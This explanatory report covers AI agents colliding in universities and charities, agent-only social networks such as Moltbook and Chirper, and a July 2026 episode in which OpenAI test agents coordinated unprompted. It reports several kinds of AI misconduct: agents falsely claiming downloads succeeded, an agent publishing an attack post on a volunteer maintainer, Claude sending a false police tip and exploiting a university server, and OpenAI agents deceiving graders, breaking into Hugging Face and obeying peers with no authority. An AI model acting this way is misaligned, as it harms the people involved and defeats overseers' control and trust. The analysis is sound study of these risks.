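Overlap can begin when offices adopt AI separately. *AI Adoption in Research Administration at Emerging Research Institutions* (Ruediger, MacDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes two workshops in late 2025 on running research offices at American institutions that win little federal research money. The 63 participants included administrators, librarians and IT managers. In most cases, their institutions had no wider AI strategy and let staff decide how to use it. An admissions office and a finance office can then each set up a tool without knowing about the other's.

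Software suppliers also add AI features to commercial platforms. Workshop participants said these often appeared unexpectedly, along with new terms and conditions. Some may only summarise text, but if an update adds one that can act, the organisation has an agent that nobody there decided to adopt.

The agents' permissions may also overlap. Suppose a finance officer's account can edit a whole student record, but the officer only changes the fee details. An agent using the same account has no such habit and may change anything the account allows.

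Without a register of agents, nobody can tell how many conflicts are possible. If 12 agents can change student records, the number of pairs that could interfere with each other is

12 × 11 / 2 = 66

If twelve offices each test only their own agent, none of them will have tested how any two agents interact. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together four UK regulators, warns in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) that errors passing from agent to agent can make it harder to establish who is responsible. It suggests that mapping the systems could help. The map would have to include agents added by software updates, which staff are least likely to know about.

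### Two agents and one student record

In a hypothetical example, a student called Maya emails her department on Monday to say that she is ill and needs to take the rest of the year off. The agent that handles the department's inbox changes her status in the student record from "enrolled" to "interrupted" and sends her a confirmation.

The university's finance system also has an agent, which the supplier switched on in its last update. Every night, it compares student records with fee accounts and corrects any mismatch. It finds that Maya is marked as interrupted but still has an active payment plan. Most such mismatches are typing errors, so the agent changes her status back to "enrolled" and sends her a bill. On Tuesday morning, the department's agent checks its earlier work, finds the wrong status and corrects it again.

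By the end of Friday night, the agents have changed Maya's status ten times, and she has received five confirmations and five bills. Both offices want the record to be right, but each agent has only half the information it needs. Unlike the agents in Anthropic's three-language test, these agents did not receive conflicting orders.

The staff may not notice. Only Maya receives messages from both agents, and she is ill. Each agent's log shows a series of errors that it found and fixed. If both agents work through staff accounts, the history of the record looks like a disagreement between two colleagues.

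The department could use a register to find out that finance has an agent and whom to call about it, but the register would not stop the agents from changing the record. A rule in the record system that lets only one office change a student's status could stop them. The finance agent would then have to report the mismatch to a person. This rule works even if nobody knows how many agents the university has, but it gives staff more work.

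### What universities and charities report

Most documented rollouts are of chatbots and writing assistants. Times Higher Education's *Caution urged over blanket roll-out of AI to staff and students* (2026) reports that the University of Manchester promised Microsoft's M365 Copilot to all 65,000 of its staff and students. All staff had access by the end of July 2026, and students were due to get it in the new academic year. Leicester was also giving Copilot to everyone, while Liverpool was still running a trial. Oxford had chosen OpenAI's ChatGPT Edu.

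The 65,000 are people who have access to an assistant or soon will. The figure doesn't show how many of them have an agent that can change a university record, so it isn't evidence that agents are interacting. Manchester had held about 50 sessions to hear how people were using the software, but Kaśka Porayska-Pomsta, a professor at University College London, still thought universities were adopting the technology too fast, without evidence or established good practice.

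The University of Kent described the demands a rollout makes on staff time in *The Hidden Work Behind Institutional AI Adoption*, written while it was preparing to introduce ChatGPT Edu. The work includes policy groups, procurement, security reviews and decisions about who gets access to what. It continues after launch, because suppliers keep adding features that need review and staff keep asking for new uses. Kent warns that if a university underestimates this work, small teams can become overstretched and responsibility split up. Kent had not yet given the whole university access, so this is a prediction by people doing the work rather than a record of failures.

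Even a careful review may not stay valid for long. *Beyond the digital divide* (Yang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff from four British universities built versions of the same agent, ADA, which helps teachers design assessments. Its behaviour varied with the platform. On Copilot, it also seemed to vary with the type of licence and with whether people used it in a browser or in Microsoft Teams. A register that listed ADA only once would hide these differences. ADA advises people in conversation, so this is not a case of agents interacting with each other either.

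The evidence on charities is thinner. Charity Digital's *The risks of agentic AI* gives an invented example in which agents count donors' pledges as money already received, and the trustees make decisions based on the inflated total. It also states that 80% of organisations have seen risky behaviour from agents, but names no source. It advises charities to give agents few permissions, start with small pilots and specify when an agent must ask a person. This is sensible, but a charity needs someone with the time to do it, and the trustees remain responsible for what the agents do.

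None of these sources reports two agents colliding over a record. Collisions may have been rare, because according to the DRCF most agents in use in March 2026 worked under close supervision and handled only a few steps, such as submitting an expense claim. But these sources were not designed to detect collisions, and an organisation with no register might not recognise one. Anthropic found its Mythos 5 agents in conflict over a shared directory because it was monitoring its own traffic. Such collisions are therefore plausible, but these accounts don't show whether any have yet happened in universities or charities, or how often.

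### What experienced users may do without noticing

Carrigan based his prediction on a job he had expected to be simple. He asked two agents, OpenAI's Codex and one running Claude Sonnet, to find his publications on Google Scholar, list them in a spreadsheet, download them and summarise them. Sonnet got stuck in loops while trying to use web pages, then reported that it had downloaded a series of papers, although the folder was empty. Codex saved text copies of web pages, and PDFs of those copies, and described them as full downloads.

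When Carrigan challenged Sonnet, it admitted the mistake and tried another method. Each agent went through about ten failed workarounds before he gave up. He suspects that software developers see fewer failures like this because they steer their agents skilfully, partly without realising it. For example, a developer might open the folder after the first download, or ask for one paper before all of them. An organisation that copied the developers' tools would not also acquire these habits.

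This is a reasonable inference, but one person's failed task is weak evidence for it. Carrigan didn't compare his results with an experienced developer's on the same task. The developers' own work may also be easier for agents, since programs often come with tests that reveal mistakes. Websites may block automated downloads however skilled the user is, and newer agents might do better.

For a short-staffed organisation, the false reports of success matter more than the failed downloads. Carrigan could tell the reports were false because he knew his own publications and looked in the folder. An administrator who asked for the publications of 200 colleagues might check only that the agent had reported finishing.

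### Where small organisations gain

During the same two weeks, Codex also analysed Carrigan's websites and built new ways to browse sixteen years of his blogging. The result was online within twenty minutes, with little instruction from him, and he expected one part of it to be useful in his work. That helps a lot if you have no web developer to call on. But Carrigan worried that people would start releasing apps without any clear idea of what they wanted them to do.

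Ruediger and colleagues describe how Southern Utah University, a small, teaching-focused institution, developed a report that automatically flags high-risk spending for someone to review. The university relied on a few people to start such projects, without formal committee oversight. This let them experiment quickly but gave more responsibility to an already small group. The university could also lose much of its knowledge about a tool if one of them left.

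Ruediger and colleagues give no figures for how much time or money the report saved. The clearest measured saving they describe was at the much larger University of California San Diego, which cut the time needed to draft changes to confidentiality agreements by roughly 70%. They conclude that the return on AI tools in research offices is still unclear. Many workshop participants were too overworked to introduce tools that might eventually reduce their workload.

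The most common use at the workshops was the kind that Southern Utah had found, in which AI picks out items for a person to check. Staff still read the documents line by line, so these tools may not have saved time, but they could help people catch more problems. There is also little risk of the collision in Maya's case, because a tool that only flags a record doesn't change it. If two tools flag the same grant for opposite reasons, someone has to spend a few minutes deciding which is right. The evidence that small organisations benefit is therefore strongest for tools that support oversight, and is of little use for judging agents that act without it.

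### An agent's attack on a volunteer

Other organisations have to deal with agents they did not adopt. Volunteers maintain matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes how a surge of poor AI-written code was straining the volunteers who review contributions. They responded by requiring every contribution of new code to have a person who can show they understand it.

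In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. It was responding to a request that the project had labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026), a label for easy jobs that help newcomers learn. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the proposal under the rule. The agent then researched his past work and published a 1,100-word blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and included some invented details.

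The agent argued that the project should judge code on its merits. This is partly right, because a rule against unsupervised agents will sometimes keep out a useful change. But someone has to review each proposal to learn its merits, and an agent can write proposals much faster than volunteers can read them. The agent later apologised but kept sending code to other projects.

Shambaugh found from the agent's public activity that it had worked at regular intervals for 59 hours without a break, and had published the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting on its own. The pattern makes it unlikely that a person was posing as the agent, but as with the posts on Moltbook, someone could still have given it instructions beforehand.

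The agent's operator then came forward anonymously. According to the account Shambaugh published, the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported comments, the operator usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. After the agent reported that people were objecting to the post, the operator told it to act more professionally but kept it running for six more days.

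The file that set the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down if it was right. The file also contained an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared. Shambaugh, who was well informed, guessed that there was a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. Nobody outside can check the operator's story, because Shambaugh had only the public activity records.

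Whichever explanation is right, the operator's lack of supervision made work for Shambaugh, who spent hours on the day of the attack writing a public response. The operator wrote only a few words in each reply. The project's maintainers could close the proposal, but they had no way to find the operator or stop the agent.

A second AI error followed when the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the dispute with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. The site later admitted that an AI tool had made them up. Shambaugh suspects that the tool invented plausible quotations because it couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI systems from copying it. Nobody had planned for the two systems to interact, and they probably never exchanged a message, but both produced false statements about the same volunteer that reached the public.

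### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. The page had not described a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model also asked the police to contact it but left the name and contact fields blank.

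Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text, not trying to deceive anyone. The blank fields fit that explanation, though a detective reading the tip couldn't have known that. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to leave forms unsent. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents in its October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task. The tip looks more like the result of incomplete instructions, since the model had no restriction to work around.

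The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* gives the dates. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, so the delay was

72 days to detect it + 9 days to report it = 81 days

The police called this an unacceptable "two-month delay". They had not noticed the tip either, because their system had marked it as spam and it never reached the unit that vets tips, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Officials did not explain why the system had treated it as spam, so we can't tell whether it would handle the next one correctly.

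Anthropic described the real-world impact of this and its other cases as minimal. That seems right here, since nobody read the tip. The delay is more worrying, because a company that builds these models and has staff who study their behaviour took more than ten weeks to notice. A charity or a lone operator would probably find it harder to notice such a case.

Models also sent submissions to recipients other than the police. Search Engine Journal reports that in another test, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final step of a form, but the model submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. An unreleased model sent a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

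In another case, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error while using a university's public analysis tool. It found a script on the university's server that would return any requested file, and used it to read the script's own code. The code had a flaw that let the model run commands on the server, and it used those commands to finish its calculations. Even a complete register of the university's own agents would have missed this one, because it didn't belong to the university.

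Anthropic stopped the testing process that had produced the tip and later cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials now require AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents. In the Philadelphia case, that requirement could have shortened only the last nine days of the delay, because Anthropic couldn't have reported the action before noticing it.

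## Social networks populated by agents

Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, accepts posts only from agents and lets people watch. It works much like Reddit, where users post, comment and vote in topic-based forums, which Moltbook calls submolts. The purpose of Moltbook is for agents to meet other agents, although nobody plans which ones will meet. In most of the earlier cases, agents met outsiders while doing some other job.

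### How an agent takes part

A person has to start an agent's registration. *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes how the owner tells the agent to read a file of instructions for registering and taking part. The site gives the agent an access key and sends the owner a link for claiming the account. To claim it, the owner confirms an email address and posts a code on X. To publish, the agent's software sends a title, a text and the name of a submolt. The site may first set a reverse captcha, a puzzle meant to admit only machines, but a person can have a program solve it.

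On each scheduled visit, the agent reads the feed and decides whether to post, comment or vote. In February, as Ning Li describes, Moltbook's instruction file set a minimum of four hours between visits. The file also suggested subjects, such as "share something you helped your human with today". By October the site recommended a visit every 30 minutes.

*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that memory files typically don't hold a full record of what the agents have read on the site. An agent can therefore argue against a post in the morning and have no record of it by the evening.

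### What the count of registered agents measures

On 3 March 2026 Moltbook listed 2,852,409 agents, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). By 1 October the figure was 2.92 million, about 2% higher. It counts registrations, which take almost no effort to create. Security researcher Gal Nagli wrote that he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent, the Russian news site Afisha Daily reported. When the security firm Wiz found that anyone could open Moltbook's database, it contained about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents each.

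Far fewer accounts were active. Ning Li collected posts and comments from the first two weeks and found 55,932 authors, 82% of whom had posted fewer than five times. In October, Exame found that owners had claimed only 214,000 accounts, or 7.3%. Even claimed accounts may be inactive, since an owner can claim one and then abandon it.

### After the viral weeks

Meta confirmed on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook, and the founders joined Meta's AI laboratory, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions* quotes Meta executive Vishal Shah, who valued the site as a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Seven months later, 93% of accounts were unclaimed, so the site still worked poorly as a registry.

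The site was still running in October, but a few accounts dominated it. Exame sampled 24,538 posts from the site's whole history and found that the ten busiest accounts wrote 52% of the sampled posts from June to September, compared with 6% in the viral phase. One of them, vina, averaged 410 posts a day, or one every three and a half minutes, although the public limit is one every 30 minutes. The site had more than 33,000 submolts, but 80% of the recent posts were in "general".

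Posts about building agents also rose from 15.7% of the sample to 27.6%, while those about consciousness and existence fell from 5.4% to 1.1%. Mentions of Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion that had made headlines, fell from 16.7% to 0.7%. The direction of these changes is more reliable than the exact percentages. Ning Li also found a decline in Crustafarianism but put its early share at only 0.51% of posts, presumably because the two analyses searched for different words. Most of the change came from June onward, so Exame does not attribute it to Meta's purchase.

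### Who wrote the post?

A post about machine consciousness may come from an agent that chose the subject on a scheduled visit, an agent whose owner told it what to write, or a person using an agent's access key. Readers of the site can't tell which. In the site's first days, posting as someone else's agent was easy because the open database exposed 1.5 million keys. Researchers can't read the owners' instructions to find out, because the instructions are on private machines.

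Ning Li's timing method, which relies on the regular schedule of an agent left alone, is the most ambitious attempt to separate them. For each account with at least five posts, Ning Li calculated

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Ning Li scored 9,838 accounts by how irregular they were, with zero for a perfectly regular account. Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1.0 as human-influenced. The other 29.9% fell between. An account classed as human-influenced could be a closely prompted agent or a person typing.

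The method can also misclassify an independent agent as a prompted one. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours, posts on four visits in a row, finds nothing worth posting on the next eight, and then posts again. The gaps between its posts are 4, 4, 4 and 36 hours. Their average is 12 and their standard deviation is about 14, so the account scores about 1.2 and counts as human-influenced, although no person prompted it.

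*Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of the most active accounts and found irregular timing in 99, but their typical gap between actions was under four minutes, far too short for a person to keep up. The accounts were clearly automated, but not necessarily autonomous, since a person may have written a script that specified exactly what they did.

Ning Li checks the method mainly against a shutdown that followed the security breach. The site reset every access key, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Ning Li concludes that human-operated accounts came back first. But elsewhere in the same paper, Ning Li writes that the scheduled agents came back first, because they supposedly didn't need to be reconnected.

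The paper also describes a shutdown of about 44 hours but dates it from the afternoon of 31 January to 3 February, which is about 68 hours. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports 19,753 accounts active on 2 February, so the site had probably reopened by then. If Ning Li's six hours began on 3 February, they did not include the actual restart.

The evidence about viral subjects is mixed as well. Ning Li traced six of them to their first posts. None of those posts came from a clearly autonomous account, and three came from accounts with irregular timing. The first hostile post about humanity came from an account in the middle group, and Li counted the subject as human-driven because such posts fell by a factor of seven after the restart. But a fall doesn't show that people had been writing the posts, because posts about "my human", which Li attributes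 to the site's own suggestions, also fell by a factor of almost four.

Timing is better evidence of coordination. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Ning Li's original collection, nearly all on 5 February. When more than one of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. A shared script is the obvious explanation, although the comments were unusually varied.

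Precise timestamps can also show that a machine sent a message. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, uses them to argue that three Moltbook agents were not being operated by hand. An owner can still set an agent's topics in advance, so Ning Li's 15.3% is best read as the share of frequent posters that kept a regular schedule. The share that chose their own topics could be higher or lower.

### Homophily and influence on Chirper

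Chirper, an older network modelled on X, avoids part of this problem. Each of its agents, called Chirpers, starts with a personality description and acts without human direction. The software repeatedly prompts the agent to choose from a list of actions, such as posting, replying, searching, liking a post or following another agent. Each agent also has a memory of its past posts and actions. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million posts and interactions by 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024.

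Hashemi and Macy first looked for homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to connect. They used a language model to turn each post into 384 numbers representing its meaning, then averaged the numbers across each agent's posts to represent the agent. Agents in the same cluster of the follow network were 1.22 times as similar to each other as to random agents outside it. Cluster members might have grown alike after connecting, so the researchers also checked similarity at the moment of following. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow a similar agent, which is better evidence that similarity came first.

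Social influence means that an agent's behaviour changes because of what others do. Hashemi and Macy measured it by tracking how similar connected agents became the longer they were connected. Similarity grew about sixfold in a year. It also grew among 4,805 agents that had no backstory, so shared backstories can't explain it. Over the same period, agents' posts came to resemble their backstories less.

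This fits social influence, but a change in the underlying models could also have made all the agents more alike, even if neighbours never read each other. Hashemi and Macy found that a commercial detector recognised Chirper posts as machine-written more easily over time. They suggest that agents reinforced each other's style, but a model change could have had the same effect. Comparing neighbours with agents that had been on the site equally long but never connected would help to separate the two explanations. Hashemi and Macy describe their study as descriptive rather than causal.

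Information about neighbours helped to predict an agent's opinions. A model given only backstories predicted whether agents leaned liberal or conservative with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy out of 100) of 64.2. Adding the neighbours' posts and opinions raised the score to 69.2. But homophily alone could explain this improvement, since an agent that follows like-minded agents is easier to predict from them even if they never influence its opinions.

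### Toxic posts without toxic circles

About 31% of Chirper's agents posted at least one message that Google's Perspective software, which scores text for abusive language, rated as toxic. Humans were a major subject of these posts, often with the hashtag #KillAllHumans, while other agents used #SaveHumanity. A high score reflects a post's wording and doesn't show that the agent was angry. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) makes the same point about emotion labels on Moltbook posts.

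In one respect the agents resembled people. Most toxic posts came from many moderately toxic accounts, not from a few extreme ones. The difference lay in who followed whom. Hashemi and Macy measured this with the assortativity coefficient, which is 0 when toxic and non-toxic accounts mix at random and 1 when they follow only their own kind:

| Accounts counted as toxic | Chirper | Human network, news | Human network, midterm elections |
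|---|---|---|---|
| At least one toxic post | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.125 |
| At least four toxic posts | 0.100 | 0.228 | 0.200 |

Toxic people tend to gather with other toxic people, and toxic agents did so about half as much. This may be because agents rarely cut ties over an insult, but the coefficients don't establish the cause. Part of the difference may also come from the subjects discussed, since the human networks formed around news and elections, where people already take sides. About 80% of the agents that had posted something toxic got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, while the other 20% got far more on their toxic posts.

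### Interaction without adaptation

Li and colleagues set a stricter test for Moltbook. They define AI socialisation as a lasting interaction with other agents changing an agent's behaviour, beyond the changes that would have happened anyway. Their data run from the launch to 8 February and contain 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments. They tested individual agents in three ways:

- **Drift.** They compared the first and second halves of each agent's posts. Most agents changed little, in no common direction, and did not move toward the average of the site.
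- **Feedback.** They checked whether an agent's next posts moved toward its most upvoted ones and away from its least upvoted. The result was about the same as when they shuffled the votes at random.
- **Contact.** They checked whether an agent's posts became more like a post it had commented on.

The third test comes closest to measuring influence. For each comment, Li and colleagues calculated

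change = similarity of the agent's next posts to the target − similarity of its previous posts to the target

using, for example, the 20 posts on either side. The changes centred on zero and looked much like those for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. This is good evidence that a single comment rarely changes what an agent writes about. It says little about the effect of hundreds of contacts over a year, which is what the Chirper study measured, so the two findings can both be true.

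The accounts in the sample may also have made Moltbook look less responsive. Only agents that post often have 20 posts before and 20 after a comment, and Li and colleagues found that the busiest agents drifted least. Two of the four accounts that Ning Li identified as a bot farm, EnronEnjoyer and WinWard, wrote about 18% of the comments in the data. Li and colleagues treat every account as an agent taking part in a society, but a script that floods the site with comments is unlikely to adapt to other accounts.

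Li and colleagues also looked for accounts with lasting influence, but found that the most influential accounts changed from day to day. They then published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Thirty got no reply, and only one received valid recommendations. They conclude that the agents lack a shared social memory, though many agents may never have seen the questions. The average direction of the site's content settled quickly, but that shows little about whether the agents agreed, because an average over thousands of posts stays steady even if the agents ignore each other.

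Twelve days is also a short time for an agent to become socialised. These tests measure the topics and wording of posts, so they could miss an agent that learned to check software before installing it but kept posting about the same things.

### Human-like structure

The shape of a network is weaker evidence of social life than a change in agents' behaviour, because it shows who connects to whom but not whether a connection affects either agent. On Chirper, 42.8% of follows were mutual and a few agents had very many connections, both of which match human networks. But an unusually large number of agents had between 10 and 25 connections, a pattern that researchers have linked to bots on human networks. The network also lacked a clear small-world structure, in which tight groups are joined by short paths.

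On Moltbook, Ning Li found that only 1.09% of links between commenters and authors ran both ways, compared with 20–30% of links in typical human networks. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the study collected only 11.6% of all comments. If it had kept a random 11.6% of the links, it would have kept only that share of the return links too, and the true rate would be

1.09% / 0.116 ≈ 9.4%

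The sample was not random, so this is only a rough guide, but even the corrected figure is well below the human range. It is not comparable with Chirper's 42.8%, because following an account once takes less effort than answering its posts.

### Imitation that has effects

Many observers thought the agents were only copying people. TechRadar reports that Simon Willison called Moltbook's content "complete slop" and argued that the agents were replaying science fiction from their training data. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether posting there is social at all or "largely an as-if performance".

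Critics who accuse the agents on Moltbook of mimicry are largely right about where their material comes from. Language models have read a great deal about religions, robot uprisings and online forums, and Moltbook gives them a forum to write in. But borrowed ideas can still spread. Rudolf Červenka, a mathematician quoted in Euro.cz's *Na Moltbooku AI zakládá náboženství, formuje odbory proti špatně zadaným promptům*, considers the agents imitators without consciousness, yet he also points out that once the first two write about a subject, others see it and build on it. People also learn most of their religions from others, and those religions still have social effects.

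Lewis describes Moltbook agents that borrowed an idea from Islamic scholars, who judge a saying of the Prophet by the chain of people who passed it on. The agents used it as a security rule for deciding which skills (add-on instructions for agents) to trust and whether a memory was authentic. Other agents in Lewis's account used the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship stays the same as its parts are replaced, to describe their own continuity from one session to the next. An agent can write such an idea into its files, where it guides later sessions, and post it for other agents to pick up.

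Lewis and Li and colleagues used datasets of the same size, both covering the site's first twelve days. Their conclusions differ so much partly because Li and colleagues looked for average effects across thousands of agents, whereas Lewis examined three agents closely. Lewis's cases show that borrowed culture can shape how an agent works, but not that this is common or that an agent that reads about the rule will follow it.

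Some effects don't require lasting adaptation. Security researchers warned that Moltbook posts could carry hidden instructions, and an agent that follows them can leak its owner's data even if it doesn't retain the post. Li and colleagues also saw thousands of posts that issued cryptocurrency-style tokens. They interpreted this as rapid coordination around an incentive, although owners hoping to make money may have prompted much of it. In experiments, where researchers can control what each agent sees, groups of agents have formed shared conventions.

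### A network with one person in it

Social.AI is a social network app in which the user is the only person among agents. The user picks types of followers, such as supporters, haters or pessimists, and when the user writes a post, dozens of agents reply at once. In *When Nobody Around Is Real*, Yu, Wu and Lan (2026) asked 20 people with little or no experience of the app to use it for a week and keep a diary.

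At first, many participants enjoyed the attention. One felt "like a celebrity", and another, stressed by exams, found the replies encouraging. The agents also gave some people practical help, suggesting a restaurant to one and prompting another to think about job satisfaction when choosing a career.

The pleasure often faded within days. Yu and colleagues coded 80 diary mentions of replies that were too alike and 75 of all positive experiences combined, though one person could contribute several mentions. One woman chose different types of follower and still got similar answers. Another participant missed the arguments of real groups because the agents "only agree with me". By the fifth day, one man felt lonelier than he had without the app.

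Participants knew that the agents were software but still reacted to them socially. One felt pressured when the agents kept asking whether she had followed up on earlier posts. Another felt guilty that so many replies were being generated for his amusement. Others found there were too many replies to read.

Several complaints were about the lack of interaction between agents. One participant noticed "no real interaction between them", and two others had wanted to browse and watch conversations, as they do on ordinary networks. On Social.AI, nothing happened unless the user posted. Yu and colleagues recommend fewer and slower replies, and agents that disagree for reasons deeper than a label such as "hater". Judging by Moltbook, letting agents reply to each other may not be enough if they answer without taking in what the others say.

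Yu and colleagues recruited participants through an American university and personal contacts, and most were under 35. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the app made people lonelier over the week. Some participants said the app had made them more eager to spend time with real people.

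## The agents that organised themselves at OpenAI in July 2026

In July 2026, agents in cybersecurity tests at OpenAI found a shared channel, tried to deceive their graders and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Unlike the agents on Moltbook, they were meant to be isolated from each other. They set up their own message board, and within days they had coordinators, mailboxes and customs for stopping each other's work.

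The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They reconstructed events from the board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

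### A request for help

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, and many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The other 7% came from the remaining 700, so an unsolved task was far more likely to come up:

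(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47 times as likely

The agent that started the board had concluded its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents working in parallel, and its first message asked them for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The founder apparently thought the agents had all discovered messaging independently.

OpenAI's agents had done something similar before. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents for it, and the next day others began to find such notes. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents often wrote the first notes as memory aids or to test a system. Another agent would find a note, infer that other agents were present and reply. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training in which agents worked together using an approved tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised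 a way to communicate, and training then reinforced that behaviour.

Several papers have since recreated parts of this episode. One of them, *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), relates it to stigmergy, coordination through traces left in shared surroundings, which biologists first described in nest-building termites. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) put 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents on an offline network. One configuration line listing a shared board was enough for them to start coordinating there, so this first step doesn't require OpenAI's models.

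In another reproduction, *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents asked each other for help much more often when their instructions said they had been trained to collaborate. This gives some support to OpenAI's explanation, but the reproduction tested the effect of telling agents about such training, not the effect of the training itself. The July board was not the only case of its kind. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) reconstructs unplanned coordination on a public wiki, and also mentions agents at the UK AI Security Institute that left each other instructions in a code repository.

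### A coordinator with no authority

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The new agent reasoned that it should build a way to delegate, "not own everything", and then sent hundreds of assignments.

The investigators' figures suggest a looser arrangement than the "sprawling hierarchy" with a "new boss" described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The first coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from close to 20% on 9 July to about 5% by the 11th, as other coordinators became busier. Different agents led the attack on Hugging Face, and the first coordinator seems to have stopped pursuing it when the agents it sent there found nothing it could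 use.

The coordinator's influence went beyond its own messages, because agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. In one project, the coordinator appointed agents to take charge, and they recruited others to run risky experiments. About a dozen more agents offered one recruit suggestions and files. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that began with the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

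Nobody had put this agent in charge, and it could not force the others to obey. It probably gained influence because it had the founder's notes and plenty of time, and because many agents were ready to take any open job. Giving orders was a small part of what happened on the board. Of the messages that the investigators could sort by type, excluding files, about 53% shared information or ideas, 27% asked for something, and 5% dealt with coordination.

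### How agents came to use mailboxes

As the board filled up, agents had trouble finding replies. On the evening of 9 July, one agent made a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody ever left a message there. About five hours later, a second agent with the same problem made its own mailbox, apparently without having seen the first, and posted instructions for using it. A few minutes later, it set out to message an agent with the same task, found that this agent had no mailbox, and posted on the main board as usual.

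The other agent used the new mailbox about five hours later and eventually made one too. Meanwhile, mailboxes appeared elsewhere on the board. An agent looked at one of these and decided to adopt the convention seven minutes after that mailbox appeared. This was about 13 hours after the first mailbox, and is the earliest clear case of copying that the investigators found. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages using mailboxes.

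Agents probably invented some of the mailboxes independently, like the 18 matching branch names in Anthropic's game experiment. So counting mailboxes alone would exaggerate how much the agents learned from each other. The transcripts helped distinguish copying from reinvention because they showed what an agent had read before it made its mailbox.

### Holds, vetoes and false authority

The agents also developed customs for managing shared things. An agent could claim a file or a job, ask the others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a file that a team needed had disappeared and its owner wasn't responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. The teammate looked up how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked the teammate.

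Other attempts went badly. One agent announced that it would go ahead with a riskier plan unless somebody vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply. Another found that its work had changed despite its request to hold and, in the investigators' paraphrase, suspected someone "reckless or malign". OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent was blocking a queue with constant updates and had ignored requests to pause.

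Agents also accepted orders from other agents that had no authority to give them. One agent had stopped because it thought it should not harm real systems without authorisation. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. The OpenClaw agents in the Northeastern study similarly gave in to strangers who made urgent requests.

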